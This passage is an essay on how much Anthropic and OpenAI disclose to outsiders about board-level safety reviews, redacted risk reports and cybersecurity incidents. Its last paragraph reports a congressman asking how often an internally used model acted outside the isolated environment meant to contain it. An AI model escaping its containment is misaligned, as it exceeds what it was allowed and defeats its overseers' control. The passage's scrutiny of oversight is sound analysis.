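Anthropic publishes redacted versions of its Risk Reports, so outsiders can read most of the main document its directors receive. It discloses each redaction and tries to give a brief reason. It does not publish the internal criticism that goes to the board with the report, or the board's discussion. OpenAI does not publish the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or the minutes of its board's safety committee.

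Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's directors saw all three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether anyone gave them a probability alongside the phrase "cannot rule out". They also can't tell whether a director at either company has ever asked for a further test and been refused. A committee that never publicly delays a launch may be too weak, or its members may have settled their doubts in private.

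Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a model attacked a network could help a criminal. Withholding simple counts is harder to justify. In September 2026, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not answered most of his questions about its cybersecurity incidents. One was how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside the isolated environment meant to contain it. Anthropic's directors could ask for the same number, and they would learn something useful even if nobody had counted.
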